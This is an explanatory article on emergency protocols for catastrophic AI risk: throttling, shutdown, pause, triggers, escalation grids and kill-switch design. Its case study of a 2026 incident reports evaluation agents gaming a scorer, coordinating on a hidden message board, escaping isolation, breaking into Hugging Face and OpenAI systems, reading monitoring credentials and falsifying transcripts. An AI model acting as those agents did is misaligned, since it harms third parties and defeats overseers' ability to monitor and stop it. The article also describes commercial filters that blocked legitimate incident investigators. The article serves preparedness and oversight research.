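# Emergency Protocols for Catastrophic AI Risk and Their Links to Compute Governance and Throttling

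## What an AI emergency protocol is, and where computing power comes in

An AI emergency protocol is a rule, fixed in advance, that sets out which signs of danger lead to which action, who takes it and how fast. Power stations, stock exchanges and computer-security teams have long used such rules. For AI, the idea is only a few years old, and much of it is still only proposed. The proposals often focus on computing power, or compute, because no AI system can learn or run without it, and most of it is in a fairly small number of large data centres that an outsider can find, count and disconnect.

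### The emergencies in question

Civilisational-scale risk is the risk of harm so large or lasting that humanity could not recover, or would lose control of its future. The related terms in US federal law (text on GovInfo) are "global catastrophic risk", which could significantly harm or set back civilisation across the world, and "existential risk", which could end in human extinction. Writers on AI incidents often use a lower threshold. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) counts several million deaths, or severe disruption of the global political order, as catastrophic. Humanity could recover from some events of that size, but a protocol still has to cover them because nobody is likely to know in the first hours of an incident how severe it will become.

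Discussion centers on four kinds of emergency. One is loss of control, in which the people responsible for an AI system can no longer direct or stop it. The 2026 International AI Safety Report reserves the term for cases where regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) adopts that definition. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) applies the term more loosely, to cases where human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI and the consequences might be catastrophic. The difference matters in practice because the term already appears in laws and company policies. Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) objects that policymakers have to act on the term without a shared understanding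 of what it means.

An AI model that follows instructions can still contribute to mass casualties if someone uses it to get dangerous help. O'Brien and colleagues imagine attackers who bypass a commercial model's filters and obtain, among other things, a process for developing airborne rabies.

Runaway automated research is harder to recognise. An AI system that can do the work of AI researchers might produce more capable successors faster than people can check them. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) counts such a system as catastrophically dangerous even if it could not do great harm itself, and suspects that developers will be especially tempted to build it because the danger is less visible.

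The fourth case is war between states over AI. Barnett thinks that enforcing an international limit might, in extreme cases, require military force against another country's AI projects. He also expects that a war between the United States and China would wreck the diplomacy that any joint limit depends on and give both sides a stronger motive to build more advanced systems.

### Five steps

A complete protocol has five steps: detect, decide, restrain, verify and restore. In another fictional case from O'Brien and colleagues, a company goes through most of them. The company raises the number of prompts that customers may send its model each hour, and users discover that they can now run autonomous agents on it for long stretches. Journalists then reveal that agents built on the model are running a campaign to destabilise a small country's government. The company's security team picks up the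 reports (detect) and takes them to the head of information security, who already has a plan for this type of event (decide). The company brings back the hourly limit for everyone except customers it has approved in advance, such as emergency services (restrain). Several months later, after identifying the culprits and adding further controls, it lifts the limit (restore).

Verification plays little part in that story because the company restrains its own system and knows whether it has done so. It becomes a separate step when one party imposes the restriction and another has to carry it out. A government that orders a developer to stop a model needs evidence that the model has stopped, and two rival states that agree to stop each need evidence that the other has done so.

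Other authors divide the process differently. O'Brien and colleagues, who took their scheme from computer security, begin with preparation. Gruetzemacher lists detection, verification, response and recovery. By verification he means confirming that the emergency is real before responding. He divides the response into containment, which stops the incident from spreading, and neutralisation, which removes its cause. If the operators lift containment before removing the cause, the incident can spread again.

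### The stock-exchange precedent

US stock exchanges have a protocol of this kind. It stops trading at preset thresholds, so nobody has to judge on the day whether a fall is justified. *Stock Market Circuit Breakers*, an official guide for investors, sets out the rules. When the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, falls 7% below the previous day's close, all trading stops for 15 minutes. A 13% fall brings a second 15-minute stop, and a 20% fall closes the market for the day. From 3:25 p.m., only the 20% trigger applies.

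The present thresholds took more than two decades to reach, a history set out in the order that made the current rules permanent, *Self-Regulatory Organizations; New York Stock Exchange LLC; Notice of Filing* (2022), from the US market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The SEC approved the first version in 1988, after the crash of October 1987. A fall of 250 points in the Dow Jones index closed the market for an hour, and a fall of 400 points closed it for two. The breaker first tripped in October 1997. The lower trigger was then 350 points, but share prices had risen so much that this was a fall of only 4.5%. Trading resumed after half an hour, and the market soon fell past the second trigger. The SEC then replaced points with percentages. In the "flash crash" of May 2010, the market dropped 9% and rebounded without reaching the lowest trigger, then 10%. The SEC lowered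 the thresholds to their present levels in 2012.

The 2012 version of the circuit breaker was first used in a real emergency in March 2020, when it tripped four times in ten days. Each time, exchanges and regulators had opened a conference call before the index reached the trigger. Trading stopped on time in more than 9,000 share listings and about 900,000 series of options. About 5,000 options trades went through after the halts began, and these were void. Every security was trading again within 30 minutes of the end of each halt. The order also commits the New York Stock Exchange to regular tests, and to a joint report with the other exchanges within six months of any future halt. The exchange claimed that the halts had calmed the market. The SEC found the evidence "not conclusive", though it saw no sign of harm.

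A stock exchange's circuit breaker is easy to run for two reasons that don't apply to AI. First, everyone sees the same index number at the same moment, whereas Somani and colleagues found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. Second, an AI system might look for ways around a halt, which a falling market cannot do. Gruetzemacher bases his scheme on this second difference. He recommends automatic breakers with a quick reset for accidents, such as many AI systems interacting too fast for people to follow, citing stock exchanges, electricity grids and the rapid shutdown systems of nuclear reactors as models. For an AI system that actively resists control, he recommends escalation, in which people authorise each harsher step at a higher level and keep it in force until they have confirmed that the threat is gone. He would mostly avoid automatic triggers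 for the most drastic measures, such as shutting down power grids, because a false alarm could itself be a catastrophe.

In AI, the idea of an emergency protocol first appeared in developers' own security planning, with O'Brien and colleagues (2023). Government planning followed. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024) examined how well the US federal government could detect and respond to AI threats. In 2025, the research organisation RAND published work by Somani and colleagues, and CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, pressed for federal capacity to contain serious incidents. China issued an emergency response guide for generative AI services in September 2025, according to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025). By July 2026, a bill on the subject, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), had reached the US House of Representatives.

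### Slowing, stopping and halting

In public debate, "switching it off" often refers to several restraints that differ in what they stop, who can apply them, and how quickly they work.

| Measure | What it stops | Who can do it | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Throttling | Nothing completely: the system gets less compute, runs more slowly or serves fewer people | The developer, or a cloud company that hosts the model | At once, if the controls already exist; an automatic trigger can do it |
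| Suspension | Access, for one account or for all users; the model stays intact and may still run inside the company | The developer | At once for one account; for everyone, critical users need a fallback |
| Shutdown | Every running copy that the operator controls | The developer, or whoever runs the data centre | Quickly, if the operator knows where all the copies are |
| Pause | Training, testing or deployment, for a time | One developer alone, or several by agreement | As fast as managers decide, or as slowly as competitors agree |
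| Halt | Frontier AI development, lastingly | States, with means of checking one another | Probably months or years of negotiation |

Throttling covers several controls. O'Brien and colleagues list caps on the number of prompts, on the calls a model can make to other software, on its users and on the applications that others build on it. A developer can impose such a cap on weak evidence, because a mistake does little harm. Shutting a model down is a much harder decision, because it can break the products of every customer who has built on the model, and in some industries people might die as a result. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days, but O'Brien and colleagues point out that hardly anybody depended on either by then.

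An emergency shutdown of one popular model could disrupt daily life more, on the day it happens, than an international halt would, so the table is not a simple scale from mild to severe. A company that pauses training can keep selling the models it already has. Even the international halt Barnett describes would leave existing AI systems in service unless they are catastrophically dangerous. It would forbid only training above a set size and research that undermines that limit.

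### Training a model and running one

An AI model consists mainly of its weights, a very long list of numbers. Training is the process that sets them. Specialised chips, usually graphics processors (GPUs), work through an enormous quantity of text and other data and adjust the weights a little at a time. The size of a training run is the total number of arithmetic operations in it, each of which counts as one FLOP:

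total FLOP = chips × operations per second per chip × share of that speed in real use × seconds

Suppose a developer uses 10,000 chips for a run that lasts 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds. Each chip can do 10^15 operations per second, and the run uses 40% of this speed. The total is roughly 3 × 10^25 FLOP.

Inference happens after training, when someone sends the finished model a question and chips use its weights to compute an answer. It needs far less hardware than training. Barnett says training a frontier model, one of the most capable of its day, takes 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs, while running a single copy takes "only a few". With the figures above, a cluster of eight chips would need about 300 years to repeat the training run, but could run the finished model immediately if it fits in its memory.

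Restraining training therefore means monitoring the relatively few large sites. Restraining inference so that nobody anywhere runs a certain model means finding every small cluster that could hold a copy. The weights of the leading openly available models come to about one terabyte, which fits on a portable hard drive. Ordinary training also leaves many copies on different machines, along with saved versions from earlier stages, and a developer that had deleted them all could not prove it to a suspicious foreign government. Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem and concludes that it would be far easier never to train a dangerous model than to contain one. This matters even more for models that can do AI research. Such a model advances the field through inference alone, so a limit on large training runs would come too late once it exists.

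Controlling inference is still useful against harms that require running AI at a large scale. One copy of a model needs little computing power, but serving millions of people or running thousands of agents needs a lot. O'Brien and colleagues note that most AI deployments, especially large ones, run on clusters owned by cloud companies, which could detect a harmful deployment or cut it off. So throttling can limit how many copies run and how fast they work, which would weaken a mass influence campaign or a large-scale cyberattack. It would help much less if someone needed a stolen model only once, to get instructions for making a pathogen.

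Shutting down compute would also cause less collateral damage than shutting down most other things an escaped AI system would depend on. Gruetzemacher lists five such dependencies, roughly from least to most damaging to shut down: data centres, networks, autonomous robots, factories and electric power. A data centre shutdown can also be verified. If states trusted no subtler method, they could switch off their AI chips and let a rival's inspectors confirm it, though they would then lose all the benefits of AI.

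The gap between training and inference reflects how AI is built today, as Barnett stresses, and it may narrow in two ways. Newer "reasoning" models become more capable when they run for longer, so the most dangerous kinds of inference might also need large clusters, which would make them easier to police. Better methods also keep reducing the compute needed for a given level of ability, by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year on the estimates Barnett cites. Even at the lowest rate, a model that takes 10,000 chips to train today would take about 120 of the same chips in four years, and a regulator who watched only the largest sites could miss it.

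## What sets a protocol in motion

A trigger is the observation that starts a step of a protocol. AI laws and proposals use three kinds: the size of a training run, a dangerous capability found in testing, and a real-world incident.

### Size, capability and incident

The size of a training run is the only warning sign available to outsiders before the model exists. It depends on chips, time and electricity, which someone has to buy. The EU AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk once its training has used more than 10^25 FLOP, and California's Senate Bill 53 applies to developers whose models are trained with more than 10^26. The 90-day run in the earlier example, at about 3 × 10^25, would exceed the EU threshold but not California's.

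A regulator can apply a size threshold without knowing what a model does, but for the same reason the threshold misses a lot. As training methods improve, dangerous models fall below a fixed threshold. The threshold also treats models of the same size alike, even though they can behave very differently. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the break-in mainly to an internal research model of about the same scale as GPT-5.6 Sol, which played a smaller part.

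Capability triggers depend on tests. Developers question a model, give it long tasks to carry out with software tools, and run "uplift" studies, which measure how much further people get with the model than without it. Their frontier safety policies set out which results would worry them and what they would then do. Twelve companies had published such a policy by December 2025, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026). The basic form is an if-then commitment: if a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place.

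OpenAI's policy covers biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. Its highest level is "Critical", and in September 2026 the company announced that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach that level in cybersecurity. Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 for help with known weapons and CB-2 for help with novel ones. In its June 2026 system card (safety report) for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic judged that the model had not reached CB-2, but that without safeguards it could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

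Such decisions depend heavily on judgement. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it switched on stricter protections because it could not clearly rule out that the model had crossed a threshold. Tests can also miss risks. Somani and colleagues warn that models may behave differently under test than in use, that few independent evaluators check developers' results, and that anyone can modify an openly released model with little oversight. Testing can also cause an emergency. The Hugging Face attack happened during a test in which OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the full extent of its models' hacking ability.

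Incident triggers catch dangers that nobody thought to test for, including failures that arise only when many systems interact. But harm may already have begun when they apply, and somebody has to notice the incident and trace it to an AI system. Zhang and colleagues compare several rules that set reporting deadlines, none of which a developer can meet if it doesn't know its model is involved. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice gives developers two days to report serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. California allows 24 hours where there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York will allow 72 hours for safety incidents from January 2027, and each law has its own definition of what a developer must report.

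### China's four phases

China has added AI to the emergency system it already uses for earthquakes, industrial accidents and epidemics. Its Emergency Response Law divides the work into four phases: prevention and preparation, monitoring and early warning, response and rescue, and recovery and rebuilding. The National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security among the areas that need mass monitoring and prevention. The September 2025 guide for generative AI services, from the standards committee TC260, is not legally binding. It follows the same four phases, sorts incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity, and recommends automated, real-time monitoring of user inputs and model outputs.

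Zhang and colleagues argue that frontier safety policies would cover the first two phases. In the first, a developer decides which capabilities would be dangerous and ties safeguards to each threshold. In the second, it repeats its tests at set intervals, watches for suspicious requests from users, and works with its computing suppliers to look for signs that an AI system is copying itself without permission. They compare these measures to fire-resistant building codes, as opposed to fire escapes. For the response phase, they propose that developers restrict access to the dangerous model and report to regulators. For recovery, they propose investigations that assign no blame, so that the people closest to the mistake will talk about it, and exercises that replay past incidents and near misses.

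A voluntary framework from the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a social enterprise, sets a "yellow line" below each "red line", which gives the developer some warning before a model reaches the red line. A model that approaches the yellow line gets extra protection and oversight, while one that crosses the red line can face limits on its further development or release.

It is uncertain how much of this would happen in practice. China's binding rules deal mainly with content and ordinary security. Zhang and colleagues want regulators to make safety policies compulsory because promises have not been enough. Eight of the twenty companies that promised at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024 to publish a safety policy had not done so, including all three Chinese signatories. But Chinese regulators have moved quickly without a capability threshold. In early 2026, they restricted the use of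 OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, in state-owned enterprises and government agencies because of its rapid spread and worries about data security.

### From warning to escalation

Someone still has to decide how serious a warning is. Somani and colleagues found no agreed thresholds for this in their 2025 RAND report. They recommend that governments and developers first settle on a shared definition of loss of control and criteria for detecting it. They want developers to standardise their tests, write clear escalation protocols and rehearse them regularly. They want governments to share information more widely, track computing resources, consider making incident reports mandatory, and protect employees who raise the alarm. Protecting employees covers a case the other measures miss, in which staff see a warning sign and their managers do nothing about it.

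Gruetzemacher asks how severe the response should be once an emergency is known, and does not address detection. His grid has three classes, with separate measures for an AI system that resists control and for an accident among systems.

| Class | How far the response goes | If an AI system resists control | If it is an accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | At most, one data centre | Closer monitoring, isolation of the system, other AI systems sent against it | Automatic kill switches, isolated environments, points where a person must approve |
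| 1 | Significant limits on critical infrastructure | Network cuts, denial of computing power, a coordinated international response | Emergency shutdowns by regulators, division of national networks, emergency limits on compute |
| 2 | Widespread emergency shutdown | Loss of power and production, with catastrophic damage accepted to avoid something worse | Simultaneous shutdowns in several countries, separation of cross-border infrastructure |

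He classifies an incident involving a hostile system by how capable the system is and how deeply critical infrastructure depends on it. For accidents, he replaces capability with how fast events move and how tightly systems are linked. A highly capable system that has only just escaped may still depend on computers that people can identify, which gives them a short window to act. In a swarm of weaker agents spread across cloud services and home devices, no single agent matters much, but there are too many to remove.

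Gruetzemacher admits that the boundaries between classes are unclear. He also expects a sharp jump between Class 0 and Class 1, since an incident that has spread beyond one data centre has probably reached far more than two or three. This is a problem for any plan that relies on gradual escalation, because the intermediate steps may not be available when needed.

### The Hugging Face attack as a test of detection

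In July 2026, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, an evaluation in which a model has to find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI gave the tasks to tens of thousands of agents, each a copy of a model that could act on a computer, and meant to keep them isolated from one another. Some tasks turned out to be impossible. Agents given these tasks looked for ways to cheat, found one another on an unauthorised message board, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets.

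OpenAI brought in METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research to study the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counts roughly 1,200 agents on the board, more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 agents in the attack. The investigators think the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked. They also found that some agents recognised the attack was outside their assigned task but joined in anyway.

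The dates come from OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 and from Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Days since the attack began |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent on an unauthorised message board, and agents with forbidden internet access | – |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert; on-call staff let the evaluation continue | – |
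| 5 July | A second alert follows an outage; staff find a serious compromise and add safeguards | – |
| 7 July | Cyber evaluations resume | – |
| 11–13 July | Agents compromise parts of Hugging Face | 0–2 |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing which model was behind it | 5 |
| 19 July | OpenAI's monitoring tool flags unusual activity in its own systems | 8 |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack and informs Hugging Face | 9 |
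| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role | 10 |

Hugging Face was the first to notice the intrusion, through a combination of signals in its monitoring, which used language models to separate real signals from routine noise. The company then used AI agents to analyze a log of more than 17,000 events in hours instead of the usual days. It ran an openly available model on its own machines for this work because the safety filters on commercial AI models had blocked its requests, unable to distinguish an investigator from an attacker. An emergency plan that relies on commercial AI models could fail for the same reason.

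On 17 July, OpenAI, as a worried customer, asked Hugging Face whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. The alert two days later came from a separate break-in, in which agents had attacked OpenAI's internal systems. Investigators found Hugging Face credentials among the files the agents had collected, and Hugging Face recognised two of the credentials from its own investigation. If the agents had not attacked OpenAI's systems, OpenAI might have taken longer to make the connection.

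The late attribution could have had consequences beyond the two companies. Schneier (*More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, 2026) imagines the same attack by a Chinese company's model and concludes that it would have been an international crisis. For several days, Hugging Face could not have said whether the model behind the attack was OpenAI's or a Chinese company's.

The earlier warnings are the more damaging part of the record. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI missed some and failed to act on others. The company concedes that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. Although information had reached the company, in early July the leaders responsible for detecting and handling incidents did not know about the message board or understand why it mattered. OpenAI also says that the automatic review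 system in its commercial products would have flagged many of the dangerous actions, but that system was not running in the evaluation.

METR did not examine how OpenAI detected the attack, so outsiders have not confirmed the dates of the internal alerts, which come from the company. METR's own analysis was also limited, because its investigators spent only six days at OpenAI, relied heavily on AI agents that often made mistakes, and lacked data on a small part of the relevant activity. About 7% of the transcripts they evaluated contained passages that agents had successfully falsified, all on a small scale. Plans to detect emergencies from an AI system's own records need to account for such falsification.

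People still disagree about whether the attack was a loss of control. In Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell says it was, pointing to the agents' takeover of a large part of OpenAI's own computing infrastructure. Gruetzemacher's definition, however, requires that regaining control be extremely costly or impossible, and OpenAI could stop the agents by ending its own evaluations. The attack would probably be Class 0 on Gruetzemacher's grid. A protocol triggered only by emergencies that fit his definition would therefore have done nothing, although an attack on this scale was surely worth interrupting.

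### Incidents by the thousand

The Hugging Face attack was one of several such incidents. Axios reports that in the weeks after it, Anthropic and Meta both said their models had hacked real-world systems during testing. OpenAI set up a new disclosure framework. On 17 September, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) covered its first reports, which described six incidents. Later that month, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had interacted with several US government websites in unexpected ways (Global News, *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites*).

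Detection remained slow. In October, OpenAI disclosed four more incidents. It rated two of them "critical" but had taken months to discover or disclose them, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026). A lawsuit that California filed on 16 November alleges that OpenAI overlooked warnings, failed to catch the July attack on its own and admitted to at least 80 cases of agents acting outside their limits. OpenAI disputes the allegations as the state presents them, according to the Czech news report *AI se znovu vymkla kontrole a pronikla do cizích systémů* (Centrum.cz).

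Many of these cases involve little or no harm. In one that OpenAI disclosed on 18 November, an agent wrote scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient but never ran them. A protocol has to distinguish the rare emergency from a great many such cases. In late September, the newsletter post *AI: Frontier AI ‘Incidents’ go from a Trickle to a Flood* (Parekh, 2026), citing Axios, reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were examining tens of thousands of episodes.

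### Why most alarms would be false

Suppose that a real emergency occurs in one week out of 1,000. A monitoring system catches 95% of emergencies and misfires in only 1% of quiet weeks. The numbers are invented, but few real systems would be so accurate. Over 1,000 weeks, the system will on average give 0.95 true alarms and 999 × 0.01 = 9.99 false ones. The share of alarms that are real is therefore:

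0.95 / (0.95 + 9.99) ≈ 0.087, or about 9%

About ten in eleven alarms are false because quiet weeks far outnumber emergencies. For even half of the alarms to be real, the system could misfire in no more than about one quiet week in 1,050.

People can also raise a false alarm without any monitoring system. In November 2026, outages hit Microsoft, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), United Airlines and JPMorgan Chase. The Homeland Security Secretary, Markwayne Mullin, said on television that a technology contact suspected superintelligence, although Mullin was 98% certain that the outages were not cyberattacks. According to IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears*, a router installation had disrupted the FAA, JPMorgan had a software bug, and Microsoft had run short of network capacity. A protocol that cut off data centres because of the contact's suspicion would have added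 a much larger outage.

A 9% chance of a real emergency can still justify action. With these numbers, a step is worth taking if it prevents more than about 10.5 times as much harm in a real emergency as it causes in a false one. Pausing one internal evaluation easily meets that threshold, since it wastes some computing time and no customer notices. OpenAI's staff could have taken that step on 27 June. Shutting down a model that hospitals rely on is much harder to justify, and the harm recurs with every false alarm. Repeated false alarms may also lead staff to ignore later ones.

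A mild first step also leaves time for a second check. Suppose this check is as accurate as the first and independent of it. If both indicate an emergency, the probability that it is real rises from 9% to about 90%, and a harsher step becomes easier to defend. But requiring both checks to agree would confirm only about 90% of real emergencies, against 95% for the first alone. Assuming independence is optimistic, because an AI system that falsifies its records could mislead both checks. A thorough answer also takes far longer than a week. In The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months, though a narrower one could establish basic facts sooner.

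These numbers support a protocol that starts with small, reversible steps and escalates as evidence accumulates. Critics can reply that a fast emergency would be over before the second step. Gruetzemacher accepts that some losses of control could outpace human decisions. In July, more than 50 agents found the main message board within hours of its first message, and the attack on Hugging Face began less than three days later. The attack ended a week before OpenAI knew its agents were responsible. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned in September that a more capable swarm could take over the internet within 6 to 12 months. If he is right, a protocol that begins with a mild restriction and a meeting could use up the short time when a newly escaped system is still easy to find.

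The objection is strong against slow first steps, but a reversible step can be fast. An alarm could automatically freeze an evaluation and cut its network connections within seconds, and people could restart it the next day if nothing was wrong. The mechanism would have to survive an attack. Axios reports that in July, agents were able to read 956 secrets stored in OpenAI's systems, including credentials for its security-monitoring tool. Gruetzemacher argues that a compromised breaker should disconnect the system by default.

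Some emergencies would be too large for a reversible step to contain. Gruetzemacher wants very high confidence before anyone shuts down power or production, but he doubts that such confidence would come quickly. He still allows for automatic breakers with extreme thresholds for these shutdowns, in case an AI system has already destroyed people's ability to respond.

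## How developers can slow or stop their own systems

The developer is usually the first party able to act on an alarm. It runs the model on computers it owns or rents and controls users' accounts, and it can restrict both without anyone's permission. O'Brien and colleagues call the measures a developer can take at that point "deployment corrections" and sort them into five groups, ranging from blocking a single customer to destroying the model.

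They assume that people use the model through the developer's own servers. Once anyone can download the weights, the developer can stop only the copies it runs itself and can't enforce most of the listed restrictions.

### From blocking a user to destroying a model

The mildest corrections restrict who can use the model. A developer can block suspicious users with a blocklist, or keep an allowlist of customers who retain access when everyone else loses it. Both lists require the developer to know who its users are, which is fairly easy for paying customers and harder for people who use the model through another company's application.

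The second group of measures consists of the caps on prompts, calls and users described earlier, which limit how much a model does without changing what it can do. A third group reduces the model's abilities. The developer can shorten the context window, the amount of text the model can process at once, so that it loses track of long tasks. It can also reset sessions, stop customers from fine-tuning the model (training it further), filter out malware and viral genomes, or prevent the model from setting itself new sub-goals. Finally, it can retrain the model to refuse certain requests, though O'Brien and colleagues point out that this steers the model away from dangerous answers without removing the underlying ability.

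Restrictions of this kind can have a large effect. After the July attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model compromises the computers around it during ExploitGym tasks. Adding the instructions and surrounding software of the commercial ChatGPT product could reduce this tendency more than a hundredfold. OpenAI made this measurement itself, and it covers only one kind of misbehaviour, but it suggests that developers can handle some emergencies with much less than a shutdown.

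The fourth group restricts what people use the model for. A developer can ban high-stakes applications, replace a general model with narrower versions, or remove tools such as web browsing. O'Brien and colleagues do not treat returning to an earlier model as a separate group, but in their scenarios critical customers fall back on less capable systems. A fallback helps only if the older model lacks the fault, and a developer that cannot tell whether it does may have to withdraw several versions at once. The developer also has to keep the older model ready to run, with enough chips to serve the customers who will need it.

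Shutdown, the fifth group, can mean taking the model off the market, cutting the power to the part of the data centre that hosts it, or destroying the weights and related data. The developer can also add a moratorium, which keeps the model offline until independent reviewers approve its return.

Developers can combine these measures, but some threats have features that make a partial measure fail. In the airborne-rabies scenario, the attackers use a rival's leaked model to get past the company's filters. The company considers limiting access to approved customers, but realises that the attackers could use the leaked model to hack into those customers' accounts, so it withdraws its model from everyone.

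### Preparing before the alarm

A company in that position has little time to work out who decides, or what its contracts allow. O'Brien and colleagues therefore put most of the work into the first of their four stages, preparation. The developer traces each imagined catastrophe to a specific weakness, such as a dishonest employee or a flaw in account security, and sets the triggers for each correction. It writes down who does what, arranges fallbacks for customers in dangerous industries, and includes in their contracts a right to cut them off. It gets business partners and computing suppliers to adopt the same procedures, since a model may run on a partner's machines.

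The second stage is monitoring. In the third, execution, the developer first judges how serious the incident is, then applies the correction, starts the fallbacks and informs customers and authorities. The last stage is recovery. O'Brien and colleagues want one team to own the whole process and suggest a security operations centre, which large companies use to defend against hackers around the clock. They would let some corrections trigger automatically, where a failure might develop too fast for people to respond, and keep manual controls for dangers that no threshold covers.

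Even a prepared developer has a commercial reason to hesitate before slowing or stopping its system, since customers whose products break may move to a less cautious competitor. O'Brien and colleagues think that regulators, industry standards or financial incentives may have to offset this, particularly for shutdowns.

Companies that run agents on someone else's model want their own way to stop those agents. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*, Salesforce's MuleSoft division sells an "Agent Kill Switch" that can halt a single request, session or agent, or a company's entire account, and then blocks the credentials the agent needs to work. MuleSoft claims that the shutdown works even if an agent tries to evade it.

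### What throttling buys

Throttling is useful when responders need more time than the system would otherwise give them. Suppose a group of agents is doing something harmful that takes 10,000 agent-hours of work:

hours needed = agent-hours of work / agents running

With 1,000 agents, the work takes 10 hours. If the developer cuts their compute to 5%, only 50 agents can run, and the work takes 200 hours, a little over eight days. This gives the developer time to call in outside experts and to check whether the alarm is false before doing anything drastic.

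In September 2026, an agent in an OpenAI training run used a gap in the network restrictions to reach an outside chatbot. According to CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research*, an alert came about 12 minutes later, and a person acknowledged it after another three minutes. But the run continued for about two and a half hours after the alert because of confusion over whether the monitoring system should have stopped it automatically.

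With the same delays, the 1,000 agents in the invented job would complete 200 agent-hours of work in the first 12 minutes and another 2,500 in the next two and a half hours, reaching 27% of the total. If the alert had automatically cut their rate of work to 5%, they would have added only 125 agent-hours while the staff sorted out the confusion, and would have stopped at about 3%.

The calculation assumes that the work divides evenly among agents. If one agent instead needs six hours for a chain of steps, each of which depends on the one before, cutting 1,000 agents to 50 does not delay that agent if it is among the 50. To delay it, the developer would have to slow each agent down, for instance by capping its calls per hour.

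Throttling may also fail to stop small jobs. Work that needs 50 agent-hours takes three minutes at full capacity and an hour at 5%, which may still be too fast for humans to respond. Throttling does little against slow harm either. Someone who collects instructions for a weapon over several months, with a few prompts a day, will stay below any cap that ordinary customers could tolerate.

A developer can throttle only the compute it controls. In July, OpenAI's agents ran commands on the servers of Hugging Face and of Modal, another cloud company, but the model that chose those commands was running on OpenAI's computers. Throttling the model there would have slowed the attack everywhere. If the agents had copied the weights elsewhere, throttling would not have slowed those copies. If the 50 throttled agents in the example had 150 copies on stolen machines, the job would take 50 hours instead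 of 200, and the developer could do nothing further about three-quarters of the agents.

### Who can stop a run inside the company

OpenAI had detected the September problem within minutes, so the delay was more a failure of authority than of technology. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) addresses the question of authority for a hypothetical US government project to build artificial general intelligence, AI that can match people at all cognitive work. Under its design, technical staff can start an emergency pause, because the people who work directly with a model will see trouble first, and leadership can also order one. The design also sets fixed checkpoints, which the project may pass only with a positive argument that the next stage is safe.

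The first route works only if staff have a way to be heard. Hastings-Woodhouse wants a dissent channel that must resolve complaints, not just record them, with a representative who speaks for complainants so that they can stay anonymous. For urgent warnings, she points to CRITIC, the system that US agencies set up in 1959 to bring critical intelligence to the president. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time such a message took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. She also wants staff to report dangerous capabilities well before those capabilities reach the level that requires a pause, so that leadership has some warning.

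Longer pauses can require approval from more senior people. A laboratory might let any researcher on duty stop a run for a day, the head of safety extend the stop to two weeks, and only the board go beyond that. A day's pause causes little disruption and a false alarm is likely, whereas a pause of several months can interfere with contracts and worry investors. If the run restarts whenever nobody signs an extension, a reluctant manager could end the pause by doing nothing, so it is safer to leave the run stopped until someone senior approves the restart.

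After the July attack, OpenAI rewrote its rules along similar lines, making it clearer who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. When a monitor raises one of the most severe alerts, it pages staff, who must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI calls this an interim arrangement and says its goal is "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues".

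OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains how the monitoring behind these alerts works. Small detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token (a word or part of a word) it produces. They pass suspicious cases to larger automated investigators, which read the model's reasoning and actions. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes, so the whole procedure can take an hour. The monitoring adds about 20% to the compute that the monitored work uses. On a fixed compute budget, that leaves about 83% for the work itself, so the monitoring acts as a mild, permanent throttle on OpenAI's own research.

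OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a system of the same name in which each research job needs an identification number. The software that runs the model checks that the job still has permission before producing any output. If a person or a monitor withdraws permission, the job stops receiving output within 35 seconds. CIOL explains that the rest of the job's program may keep running, but without a model to direct it. If Control Room itself fails, the model stops, which is the default Gruetzemacher recommends for a compromised breaker. A technical fault can therefore interrupt legitimate research. Control Room covers only internal research, and OpenAI says its commercial products already had their own means of taking a model offline.

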